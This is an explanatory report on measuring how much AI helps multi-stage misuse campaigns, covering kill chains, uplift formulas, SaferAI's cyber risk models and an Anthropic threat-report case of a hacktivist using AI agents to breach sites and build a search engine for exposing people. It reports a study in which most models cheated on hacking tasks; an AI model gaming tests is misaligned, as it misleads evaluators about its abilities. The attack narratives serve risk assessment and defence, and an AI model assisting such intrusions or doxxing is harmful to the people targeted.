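# Assessing AI misuse when AI helps at several stages of one campaign

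## Multi-stage campaigns and the meaning of uplift

AI misuse is the deliberate use of artificial intelligence to cause harm, for example to break into computer networks, defraud people, spread propaganda or develop weapons. Companies and governments that assess the danger mostly test one task or one kind of harm at a time. But criminals and state agencies work through a series of steps, and a language model that can write, translate and program may help with several of them. Estimating what AI adds to the whole series is harder than estimating what it adds to one step, and requires agreed terms first.

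Take an invented fraud. A group wants to sell shares in an investment fund that does not exist, and it has to complete five stages:

1. Choosing targets. The group draws up a list of people who have savings and an interest in investing.
2. Building a false identity. It invents an investment adviser, with a photograph and a career.
3. Publishing false news. To win trust, it puts articles praising the fund on websites that pass for independent news outlets.
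4. Making contact. The "adviser" writes to people on the list and answers their questions.
5. Collecting the money. Victims pay, and the group moves the money out of the banks' reach.

If the banks stop every payment, the group earns nothing, however convincing its adviser was.

The fraud as a whole is a *campaign*, a series of actions by one actor or group towards one harmful goal, and a *stage* is a distinct part of it. A *domain* is a category under which people assess AI risk, such as cyber, biology, influence operations or fraud. Four of the stages above fall under fraud, and the false news falls under influence operations. Other assessors would divide the domains differently. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) sorts misuse of the company's Claude models into seven areas, one of which is surveillance. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers,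 names only three areas on which developers are coming to agree in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025): weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyber threats and autonomous behaviour by AI systems. That list covers risks of catastrophic scale and includes neither fraud nor propaganda.

*Compound misuse* is the use of AI at two or more stages of one campaign. For example, a group that uses AI only to write false articles is misusing it at a single stage, but the misuse becomes compound if the group also uses AI to answer victims' questions.

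### Three forms of compound misuse

People use phrases like "AI across the whole attack" for three different situations, and each causes a different problem in measuring AI's effect.

Many stages can fall within one domain. In a network intrusion, an attacker might use AI to survey the target's systems, then to write malicious software, then to sort the stolen files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such a sequence a "cyberattack chain" and discusses AI support at several of its steps. Because every stage involves cybersecurity, one team of specialists can, at least in principle, assess the whole sequence.

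A campaign can also cross domains. For example, an intruder might steal a political party's emails and then have AI write misleading articles around them. A cyber team would assess the break-in, and an influence team would assess the articles. Unless someone combines the two assessments, nobody estimates how much the theft helped the propaganda. The invented fraud has the same structure, since the false news exists only to make the later contact more believable.

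Finally, one campaign can use several AI models. The fraudsters might use one company's model for their conversations and a freely downloadable model for the adviser's photograph. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that two models with slightly different abilities could do more harm together than either could alone. A safety test of one model will miss this combined harm, and so will a company that can see only how its own product is used. A campaign can involve several models whether it stays within one domain or crosses domains. A single hacktivist whom Anthropic investigated both compared findings from different models and turned stolen data into a tool for exposing individuals.

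### How analysts divide an attack into stages

The best-known division comes from Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*. The three worked at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, and they borrowed the term "kill chain" from American military doctrine, which breaks an attack into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Their chain for computer intrusions has seven steps:

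- reconnaissance, or researching and selecting the target
- weaponization, or packing a malicious program into something deliverable
- delivery
- exploitation, which sets the program running
- installation, which secures lasting access
- command and control, which opens a channel back to the attacker
- actions on objectives, most often the theft of data

An intruder has to get through all seven steps, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attempt. For the same reason, AI that helps greatly with six steps may achieve nothing if the seventh still fails. Hutchins and colleagues also point out that persistent attackers try repeatedly, changing their methods as they go. This complicates measurement, because a blocked attempt does not end the campaign, and a tool that makes it easier to try again can help an attacker even if it makes no single attempt more likely to succeed.

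The non-profit MITRE publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue that divides attackers' behaviour more finely. It groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's reasons for using them. The version for company networks has 15 tactics: reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, execution, persistence, privilege escalation, stealth, defense impairment, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, collection, command and control, exfiltration and impact. Many studies list 14 because MITRE did not split "defense evasion" into stealth and defense impairment until April 2026. As of October, the 15 tactics covered 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

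ATT&CK is a catalogue of tactics rather than a sequence that every attack follows. An intruder who only wants to copy files doesn't need "impact", which covers destroying or manipulating systems, so the number of tactics in an attack is a poor guide to the number of stages it required. The catalogue also includes little about how the stages are connected. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) sorted a year of Claude misuse into the older 14 tactics and found no entry for an AI system that runs the sequence by itself and decides when to change course. In October MITRE added techniques that involve AI. Still, a table of techniques shows which kinds of work took place but can easily omit the work of carrying results from one stage to the next.

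Both schemes assume that the target is a computer network. Hutchins and colleagues define an intrusion by the breach of a trusted boundary, and MITRE describes several of its tactics in terms of "your network" or "your environment". In the invented fraud, nobody breaches anything, because the victims send the money themselves. Even cyber attacks do not all fit one set of phases. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) sets out attack phases for types ranging from phishing to ransomware, and allows for phases that do not apply to a given type.

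Propaganda also differs in having no clear moment of success. Anthropic judges influence operations using the Breakout Scale, whose six categories range from content that stays within one community on one platform to content with much wider exposure. A list of stages for propaganda therefore has to end with reaching an audience, which can happen to varying degrees.

Weapons work has physical stages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) cautions that help with information may not be enough to create a biological threat, because the actor also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. An assessment that left out these physical stages would overstate what a language model contributes.

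No common list of stages covers a campaign that crosses domains, so analysts have to write one for each case, and they can make it more or less detailed. In a fraud case, an analyst who splits "making contact" into finding an address, writing a first message and keeping up the conversation would count AI as helping at three stages instead of one, even though the fraud is the same. The number of stages at which AI took part is therefore a very poor measure of how much it helped.

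### What a model can do, what a person achieves, what harm follows

*Uplift* is the difference between what an actor achieves with the AI being assessed and a *baseline*. The baseline is what the same actor would have achieved without that AI, using the other tools available.

These definitions focus on the actor, which separates uplift from model capability and harm, which people often confuse with it. Writing fluent investment news in Portuguese, for example, is a capability of the model. If a group with no Portuguese speakers uses the model and gets replies from thirty people instead of three, the 27 extra replies are uplift at the contact stage. The harm is the money that victims lose, which could still be nothing if the group has no way of collecting payment in Brazil.

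Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose an experiment that keeps the model's ability apart from the person's. Some participants do a task with ordinary tools, others do it with AI as well, and the AI also does it alone. Writing $H$ for the performance of people without AI and $HAI$ for people with it, they define uplift as a ratio:

$$U = \frac{HAI}{H}$$

A value of 1 means that AI added nothing. The AI-alone condition shows whether the person contributed anything or merely passed on the model's output. A second ratio tests for this: $S = HAI / \max(H, AI)$, which exceeds 1 only if the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

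Ratios can be compared across tasks with different units, but they don't show the starting rate. A rise in the success rate from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both give $U = 2$, though the first adds one success per hundred attempts and the second adds forty. If people without AI never succeed, $U$ is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. The flag is useful, but $U$ is infinite whether AI raises the success rate from zero to 90% or only to 0.1%. A report of uplift should give both rates along with the ratio.

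Test performance alone is not enough to estimate harm. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that a capability test identifies a hazard and helps estimate how often it might occur, but doesn't measure whether attackers will adopt the tool or how much damage they will then do. They give the example of phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. Writing the email is a small part of an operation that also needs infrastructure and expertise, so a model that writes excellent emails may change the total harm very little.

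AI can also raise harm without making any single attempt more likely to succeed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines a "volume uplift" for this:

$$\text{volume uplift} = \frac{N_{\text{attempts}}^{\text{AI}} \times N_{\text{actors}}^{\text{AI}}}{N_{\text{attempts}}^{\text{baseline}} \times N_{\text{actors}}^{\text{baseline}}}$$

If AI lets each group of fraudsters make twice as many attempts and also triples the number of groups, the volume uplift is six. The same work separately considers "target uplift", which has no simple formula and is the extent to which attackers who used to pick small victims can take on larger and better-defended ones.

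Organisations disagree about which of these things "uplift" means. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, means a change between versions of a model. In its 2026 threat report, Anthropic uses it for how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. Two organisations can therefore report different amounts of uplift from the same model without contradicting each other, so readers have to check whether a figure measures a change between model versions, a gain in human performance or additional harm.

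### What belongs in the baseline

Comparing the fraudsters who use AI to the same fraudsters with only pen and paper would credit AI with everything a computer does. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift against search engines, openly available documents and ordinary software, and the Frontier Model Forum reserves developers' special risk frameworks for cases where a model does more than substitute equally well for existing tools.

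Existing criminal services belong in the baseline too. Criminals were selling stolen data and access to other people's networks before AI, as Anthropic notes, and commercial firms now sell covert influence campaigns. Assessors have to work out what is already for sale at each stage of a campaign. If fraudsters can buy a convincing false identity for a small sum, AI that builds one saves them little more than that sum. But AI that can converse patiently with a thousand victims at once may change what the group can attempt, if nobody sells that service.

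Other AI models are the most awkward alternatives to account for. Denying a criminal one model achieves little if five similar ones are available, and an assessment that ignores those five will overstate what the one adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made this kind of comparison central to the debate about models that anyone can download. It uses the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a release adds to what already exists. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) criticizes most evaluations for still not making the comparison systematically.

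But a baseline that includes other models changes whenever a new model comes out. Suppose the fraudsters succeed with 2 targets in 100 without AI, 5 with last year's models and 6 with a new one. The new model adds 1 success compared with last year's models, but 4 compared with no AI. If several more releases each add 1, every developer can truthfully describe its own contribution as small, even though the fraud has become several times as effective as it was without AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this problem and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the baselines in use: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and competitors' models.

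A fixed baseline also has a drawback. The Frontier Model Forum observes that it could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards (measures that limit harmful use, such as refusals and account bans). The disagreement is partly about which decision the number should inform. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what that model adds beyond what other models offer. A government asking how AI has affected fraud needs a baseline that excludes AI but includes search engines and the criminal market. An assessment of a whole campaign should give both figures, because neither can be calculated from the other.

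### The kinds of evidence

Risk models estimate the chance of success at each stage and combine the estimates, often using expert judgement where data are missing. In threat reports, AI companies and security firms describe real campaigns of misuse that they detected and investigated, usually without a comparison group. In uplift trials, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results, using harmless substitute tasks when the real ones would be too dangerous. Researchers also test models directly, including agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out many steps. Some of these tests take place on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where attacks can do no damage. In an end-to-end test, the agent succeeds only if it completes every required stage. Company risk thresholds are rules for acting on such evidence. For example, a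 capability threshold is a level of ability in one domain at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards.

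## How help at single stages changes the odds of a whole campaign

Take the invented investment fraud again, and suppose that the group has an even chance at each of its five stages. It earns nothing unless it completes all five, so its chance of collecting any money is 0.5 multiplied by itself five times, or about 3.1%. The same *product rule* holds for any campaign in which every stage is necessary:

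$$P(\text{success}) = P(s_1) \times P(s_2 \mid s_1) \times \dots \times P(s_n \mid s_1, \dots, s_{n-1})$$

Here $s_1$ stands for success at the first stage, $s_2$ for success at the second, and so on. The vertical bar means "given", so each term after the first is the chance that a group completes a stage when it has completed the earlier ones.

If AI raises the chance of success at each of the five stages from 50% to 60%, the chance that the whole fraud succeeds rises from 3.1% to $0.6^5$, or 7.8%, which is about 2.5 times as high. Someone who tested the AI at only one stage would measure a ratio of 1.2 and might well think the effect too small to matter.

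### Bottlenecks

The picture changes if AI cannot help at one of the stages. Suppose the banks have become so strict that the group has a 2% chance of collecting the money, with or without AI:

| Case | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI raises all five stages from 50% to 60% | 3.1% | 7.8% | 2.5 |
| AI raises four stages from 50% to 60%, payment stays at 2% | 0.13% | 0.26% | 2.1 |
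| AI raises four stages from 50% to 100%, payment stays at 2% | 0.13% | 2% | 16 |

The bottleneck hardly affects the ratio, because its 2% chance of success appears in both columns and cancels out. But it keeps the campaign's overall chance of success near 0.26%. Even with perfect help at the other four stages, 98 campaigns in 100 would fail.

The bottleneck is also where new help could make the most difference. Help at a stage that already succeeds half the time can at most double the campaign's overall chance of success, while help at a stage that succeeds 2% of the time could in principle raise it fiftyfold. This is why the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to identify the stages of an attack where AI help would be necessary or a large advantage. Bottlenecks can also ease over time. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats it as an open question whether, and how quickly, AI will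 begin to help at stages where it now adds little.

SaferAI, a non-profit that builds quantitative models of AI risk, has a measure of how much each stage holds an attack back. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment* it calls the measure "normalized surprisal". If $p_t$ is the chance of success at stage $t$, given success so far, the stage's share is

$$\frac{-\log p_t}{\sum_j -\log p_j}$$

In the fraud with strict banks, payment accounts for 59% of the total before AI and 66% after AI has raised the chance of success at each of the other four stages to 60%. Help at other stages makes the remaining obstacle relatively more important, so a defender knows where to spend money.

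### Hours of work

A stage can also hold a campaign back by taking up time. Suppose the whole fraud takes 100 hours of work, and AI cuts 60 of those hours by 90%. The 60 hours shrink to 6, the other 40 remain, and the group now needs 46 hours per campaign. In the time it used to spend on one campaign it can run about 2.2. Even if AI did the 60 hours' work instantly, the remaining 40 would hold the group to 2.5 times its former number. In general, if AI makes a share $f$ of the work $k$ times as fast, the number of campaigns rises by a factor of

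$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. For labour, it implies that as AI models improve, the range of tasks a model can take on soon matters more than how well it does the ones it has already taken over. A better model that cut the same 60 hours by 99% would raise the factor only from 2.2 to about 2.5. A model no better at that work, but able to cut another 20 hours by 90%, would raise it to 3.6.

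An assessor has to know how much work remains after AI speeds up some stages, and even specialists disagree about this. SaferAI asked cybersecurity experts about ransomware, in which attackers lock up a victim's files and demand payment. The experts described the technical work of finding flaws and writing code to exploit them as the slowest part, and thought AI could shorten it drastically. SaferAI's own estimate of the time such groups need puts more weight on moving through the victim's network by hand, finding the backups and negotiating. If SaferAI's estimate is right, the same AI model would save attackers much less time than if the experts are right.

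Money can also limit the number of attempts. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, expects falling costs to let less sophisticated actors mount attacks. In *A Mythos moment?* (2026), BIS estimates that some attacks with AI cost as little as $50 to $100 each. At such prices, computing costs are unlikely to stop a group from making more attempts, and the hours that people still have to work become the tighter limit.

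### When better odds and more attempts multiply

The expected number of successes is the number of campaigns times the chance that each succeeds. Suppose the fraudsters used to run 20 campaigns a year, each with a 3.1% chance of success, and with AI they run 43, each with a 7.8% chance. Expected successes rise from about 0.6 a year to 3.4. That is about 5.4 times as many, because they run 2.15 times as many campaigns and each is about 2.5 times as likely to succeed.

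The multiplication depends on what the group does with the time it saves. If it spends that time on more careful work, its odds improve but it runs no extra campaigns. To run more campaigns, it must also find twice as many suitable victims. If the first 20 campaigns used up the most trusting people on the list, the next 23 will each have a lower chance of success.

When attempts fail also affects how much time they take. Most failed attempts end early and take little time. SaferAI's ransomware model assumes that half of all attempts fail after one day's work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter run for ten, for an average of 4.25 days. If AI got half of the quick failures through to the ten-day stage, the average would rise to 6.5 days, and a group with the same staff could make about a third fewer attempts. Better odds at the early stages can therefore offset some of the increase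 in the number of attempts.

The effect of AI help also depends on whether the attacker needs only one success. An intruder who wants one party's emails has no use for breaking in five times. If attempts are independent, 20 of them at 3.1% give a 47% chance of at least one success, and 43 at 7.8% give 97%. The chance only doubles because it cannot exceed 100%. The damage from ordinary crime has no such limit, since every victim adds to it. GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, points out in *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* that companies' safety frameworks typically look for single events that do large-scale harm, while cybercrime does its harm through many scattered incidents. Such a framework could completely miss a fivefold rise in small frauds.

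### What the simple arithmetic leaves out

The product rule is exact only if each stage's chance is the chance of success given that the earlier stages succeeded. Suppose half the people on the list are trusting and have a 90% chance of falling for each of two stages, while the other half are wary and have a 10% chance. The average at each stage is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25% for both stages. The true figure is 41%, because the people who fall for the first stage are mostly the trusting ones. An assessor who measures each stage on fresh subjects and multiplies the averages will underestimate this fraud's chance of success.

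Many campaigns also have more than one way through. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the report that sets out its cyber models, SaferAI distinguishes three arrangements. Under AND, the attacker needs every technique, and the chances multiply. Under OR, any one technique is enough and the attacker can try them all, so that for two independent techniques

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A)P(B)$$

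Under CHOICE, any one route is enough, but the attacker can try only one. Suppose the fraudsters, with only a 2% chance of getting money through the banks, find another way to get paid that works 30% of the time. If they can try both, payment succeeds 31% of the time, and the fraud's overall chance of success rises about sixteenfold, from 0.26% to about 4.1%. That is a far larger increase than AI's help at the other four stages produced. If they can try only one, they need to pick well, because choosing at random would give payment a 16% chance of success. A test that measures how well a model performs a fixed list of steps would miss this kind of help, and SaferAI lists AI's ability to plan and strategize among the things its own models capture poorly.

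A stage can also succeed to different degrees. The fraudsters may complete stage one with a good list of names or a bad one, and the difference shows up later, when they make contact. SaferAI treats each stage as passed or failed, and in some scenarios gives early research a 100% chance and counts its quality at later stages. This is workable, but it makes the later stages harder to estimate. Treating stages as passed or failed can also hide harm. An intruder who steals a company's files but then fails to encrypt its computers has failed by the product rule, even though the company has lost its files.

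AI help can also introduce mistakes that carry over into later stages. Suppose that each of the first four stages, when AI assists, has a one in ten chance of leaving a hidden fault, such as an inconsistency in the adviser's career that a careful victim will notice. All four stages will be free of faults about 66% of the time. If any fault ruins the fraud, its chance of success drops from 7.8% to 5.1%, and the uplift drops from 2.5 to 1.6. A test that gives the model fault-free material at the start of every stage will not detect these losses.

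Finally, defenders adapt. If banks responded to the extra fraud by stopping half of the payments they now let through, the chance would fall from 7.8% to 3.9%, only about 1.2 times the figure without AI. SaferAI holds defences constant, arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI sooner. BIS partly supports this, finding that AI strengthens both attack and defence but that the costs may favour attackers. Still, a model with constant defences is better suited to the months after a new AI system appears than to later years.

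### SaferAI's nine cyber risk models

SaferAI published its nine models in December 2025, and they remain an unusually full attempt to put real estimates into this arithmetic. Each describes one type of attacker, target and method. SaferAI drew partly on the attack types in Google DeepMind's attack-chain framework and ranked attackers on a scale from OC1, amateurs with up to about $1,000 for an operation, to OC5, the top-priority operations of leading states. For each scenario it estimates yearly damage as

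$$\text{actors} \times \text{attempts per actor} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

The baseline assumes that attackers get no useful help from AI. In the most fully documented scenario, groups of about ten criminals use ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees. SaferAI takes the stages from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and includes a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack. It treats preparation as certain to succeed. The chance of success at the other nine stages ranges from 50% for getting malicious code to run to 90% for collecting files. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 6.4% chance that the whole attack succeeds. With 10 groups each making 200 attempts a year, and about $0.8 million of damage per success, the baseline damage is $102 million a year.

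Some of these numbers are rough estimates. SaferAI arrived at 10 groups, with a range of 1 to 40, by multiplying an assumed 700 ransomware affiliates by a series of assumed or surveyed shares. Its three rough calculations of the number of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400, and it chose 200. As a check, it calculated that all ransomware criminals together would take about $600 million if they earned as much per person as those in the model. That is reasonably close to the $813 million in ransoms that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted for 2024. The check gives some support to the baseline but doesn't test the estimates for AI.

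To estimate AI's effect, SaferAI had to link test scores to crime. It used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that people had reported for a reward. SaferAI then ran a *Delphi study*, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and estimate again. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists it approached took part. They estimated, for example, how likely the criminals would be to complete a given stage with an AI that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. For each answer they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, this format reduces overconfidence. One scenario required 50 such answers from each expert,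 cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

The last step was *Monte Carlo sampling*. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The result is a spread of possible damage instead of a single number. Each round uses only one expert's values, so a pessimist's answers stay together and the extremes do not average out.

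All nine of SaferAI's models cover only the cyber domain. The scenario that comes closest to linking separate operations involves a criminal who steals passwords and sells them, with most of the harm occurring only after a buyer uses them. SaferAI estimated that later harm fairly roughly and suggests chaining models together in future. A campaign that runs from a break-in to propaganda would also need chained models.

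### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

SaferAI compared the baseline with two levels of AI. One was the best available when it ran its simulations in October 2025. The other was a hypothetical "saturated" level, at which AI reliably solves the tasks in both benchmarks. With the AI of 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The chance of a successful attack also rose in seven, but they were not the same seven:

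| Scenario | Attacker | Expected damage with 2025 AI | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and altered invoices | OC1 | Rose, the most of all nine | Rose |
| Data theft with bought passwords | OC2 | Rose | No improvement |
| Stealing and selling network access | OC2 | Rose | Rose |
| Flooding a website with traffic | OC3 | Rose | Rose |
| Ransomware, small company | OC3 | Rose | Rose |
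| Ransomware, large company | OC3 | Fell | Rose |
| Sabotage of a small power utility | OC4 | Rose | Rose |
| Sabotage of a large power utility | OC4 | Rose | Rose |
| Espionage against an arms maker | OC5 | Fell | No improvement |

SaferAI defines *efficacy uplift* as the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. For the scenario of ransomware attacks on small companies, SaferAI obtained new estimates for five of the technical stages. With the AI of 2025, the most likely value for the chance of success rose from 50% to 61% for running malicious code, from 60% to 66% for gaining first access, from 70% to 76% for gaining higher privileges, from 65% to 70% for spreading through the network, and from 80% to 82% for the final encryption. Each gain is modest, but the five ratios multiply to an uplift of about 1.6, or about 2.1 at the saturated level.

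With the AI of 2025, the most likely number of groups rose from 10 to 12 and of attempts from 200 to 215, a volume uplift of about 1.3. At the saturated level, there are 18 groups and 250 attempts, an uplift of about 2.2. Multiplying the changes in odds and volume gives roughly twice as many successful attacks with the AI of 2025 and between four and five times as many at saturation. These products are only illustrative because, as SaferAI warns, the most likely values of skewed estimates do not combine properly. Its full simulation estimates that this one scenario, with the AI of 2025, causes yearly damage of $9 million at the 5th percentile and $1.7 billion, about 200 times as much, at the 95th.

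Volume uplift was largest for phishing and for data theft with bought passwords, while volume fell for espionage. Attempts per actor were not the main source of change in any scenario. One reason given was that more attacks raise the risk of arrest.

SaferAI assessed target uplift by comparing small and large victims of the same crime. It found no clear sign that AI would lead ransomware groups to move up to large companies, since the number of groups attacking small companies grew while the number attacking large ones barely changed. The evidence for power utilities was mixed. More attackers went after large utilities, especially at the saturated level, but successful attacks on them grew less than successful attacks on small ones.

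The bottlenecks also shifted. In the ransomware case that human experts estimated, gaining higher privileges was a bigger obstacle than spreading through the network for attackers without AI, but a smaller one for attackers with 2025 AI. First access remained the second-largest obstacle with 2025 AI but mattered less at saturation. A safeguard built around today's hardest stage may therefore need to move to a different stage when the next model arrives.

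### Human and simulated experts

The nine specialists estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, SaferAI had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different kinds of security expert. One human specialist then checked the results for implausible values. Most of the findings in the table above therefore come from simulated experts, and their reliability depends on how closely the simulation matches human experts.

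SaferAI compared simulated experts with human experts on the scenario that both groups had estimated. Their estimates of the chance of success at each stage differed by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated experts often gave figures up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of criminals or the damage per attack. These gaps grow when the estimates are multiplied together. If the estimates for actors, attempts and damage are each half of the human experts' figures, the total is an eighth of theirs. The human experts put the increase in total risk higher than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

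The disagreement is probably greatest for quantities because they have no upper limit, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1 and many of the baseline probabilities were already high, which left little room to differ. Nobody knows how many more people would take up ransomware if it became easier. In the workshop, some experts thought that newcomers could manage with old, freely available code. Others answered that the real barrier was never technical, because an established ransomware operation may want a large deposit and a reputation before accepting a partner. The human experts also allowed more room for extreme outcomes as AI improved, but the simulated experts did not. SaferAI suspects that its five simulated personalities were too similar.

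There is no record of true values to show which group was closer. Language models may tend to estimate low, since *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found that they generally rated an organisation's cyber risks lower than human experts did. But the bias may not always be in that direction, as *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier study in which simulated ratings of scenarios had a positive bias. Simulated estimates can correlate highly with people's and still be far from them. For example, estimates that were always a tenth of the human figure would correlate with it perfectly. So the evidence of high correlation that encouraged participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) is weak reassurance here.

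Some of the human answers were also odd. One expert gave a value for criminals with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI. Experts whose answers were far from the group's average did not reliably report more uncertainty.

The two scenarios in which damage fell need particular caution, because part of the fall comes from the method. The simulated experts argued that the AI of 2025 would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, and this alone lowers the average when the baseline includes a few very costly outcomes.

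### How far to trust the figures

Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people into handing over money, passwords or access. Yet the scenario with the largest uplift is phishing, which is almost entirely social engineering. The simulated experts reasonably based their figure on AI's skill at writing personal emails and researching victims, but no score in the model measures either ability. To estimate the chance that a ransomware victim pays, SaferAI resorted to Cybench, partly because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well an attacker can encrypt files. The human experts disagreed about this step more than about almost any other. Some thought that a better programmer would also be a better negotiator, and others doubted it. This gap in the benchmarks is more serious for campaigns that combine hacking with fraud or propaganda than for a purely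 technical break-in.

SaferAI advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers but says the results can help with relative questions, such as which risks to address first. Even comparisons between scenarios may be less reliable than this suggests, because the simulated experts' habits could affect one scenario more than another. SaferAI has also not yet tested the models against records of real incidents. Such a test would be even harder in biology. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that cyber experts can draw on decades of incident data, while experts on biological weapons have to reason about attacks that never happened.

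In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a reader called Fabien said he thought it would be more accurate to ask experts directly how much damage a new model will do than to multiply separate factors. Experts who answer that question can allow for more criminals taking up a profitable attack and for defenders reacting to their losses, both of which the multiplication leaves out. He argued that if experts agree about each small step but disagree about the total, multiplying the steps only hides their disagreement. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that when asked a broad question, each may have a different attack in mind. It conceded that its models treat the factors as independent and that it had not compared the two approaches.

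The objection is strong when only the total matters. But a total is of little use for deciding which stage to defend, so the separate estimates are worth making for that purpose. A less detailed breakdown is also possible. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* divides the risk from self-spreading malicious programs only into attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage, and it asked experts and forecasters about the outcome. When they were asked to imagine that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled actors develop elite attack tools, their median estimate for the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold. Asking about outcomes directly still requires guesswork, but it involves fewer estimates whose errors can multiply.

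### How far AI has moved since

SaferAI's figures for the best AI of 2025 assume a model that solves about half of Cybench and an eighth of BountyBench. Both scores are out of date. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) notes that Anthropic reported a score near 100% on Cybench for Claude Opus 4.6 and declared the benchmark saturated. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists a score of 93 for GPT-5.6 Sol on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known software flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened its estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

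Some of the recorded progress may be inflated by cheating. *Every Model Cheats* found that 21 of 22 models cheated on hacking tasks under ordinary conditions, and an inflated score would lead SaferAI's method to assign a model too much risk. A perfect score causes the opposite error, because a model that can barely solve every Cybench puzzle gets the same score as a far stronger one, and the method assigns them the same risk. SaferAI chose its benchmarks partly because no model had yet saturated them, but Cybench is now saturated.

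For Cybench, the saturated estimates are now the relevant ones, and they may already be too low. BountyBench matters more because the human experts' estimates of damage depended much more on it than on Cybench. BountyBench's public leaderboard was already missing the newest models when SaferAI did its work.

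## Reported operations that combine hacking, propaganda, surveillance and fraud

SaferAI's models describe typical attackers who stay within the cyber domain, but many real attackers go beyond it. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Several of them combined hacking with surveillance, or propaganda with tracking opponents. Anthropic chose novel or notable cases rather than typical ones. It gives each actor a code beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". The operations differ most in how much of the work people did themselves and in whether one stage supplied material for the next.

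### A lone hacktivist and a search engine for exposing people

In the spring of 2026 one French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, as well as the software companies that serve them. The campaign lasted a month, and the hacktivist accessed AI only through stolen keys, so other people paid for its use.

The hacktivist directed a group of AI agents. Some surveyed the targets' systems, from outside and after logging in, and others reviewed code or checked findings from different AI models. Claude also helped develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in website software, and the attack worked on at least four sites. Agents collected about 140,000 records, including users' political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. The hacktivist also gathered technical details of thousands of readers' browsers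 at a media outlet while searching for the editors' logins.

The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked. The stolen databases totaled an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes and held details of party donors and members, payment data, and students' application records, some of them about children. The hacktivist also took a mailbox of 15,000 messages.

The campaign then moved from hacking to exposing individuals. With AI's help, the hacktivist built a search engine that combined the newly stolen material with tens of millions of rows of other data, including national health identifiers and information from breaches of justice systems. The hacktivist published it on anonymous websites, where visitors could look up people affiliated with the targeted political movement by name.

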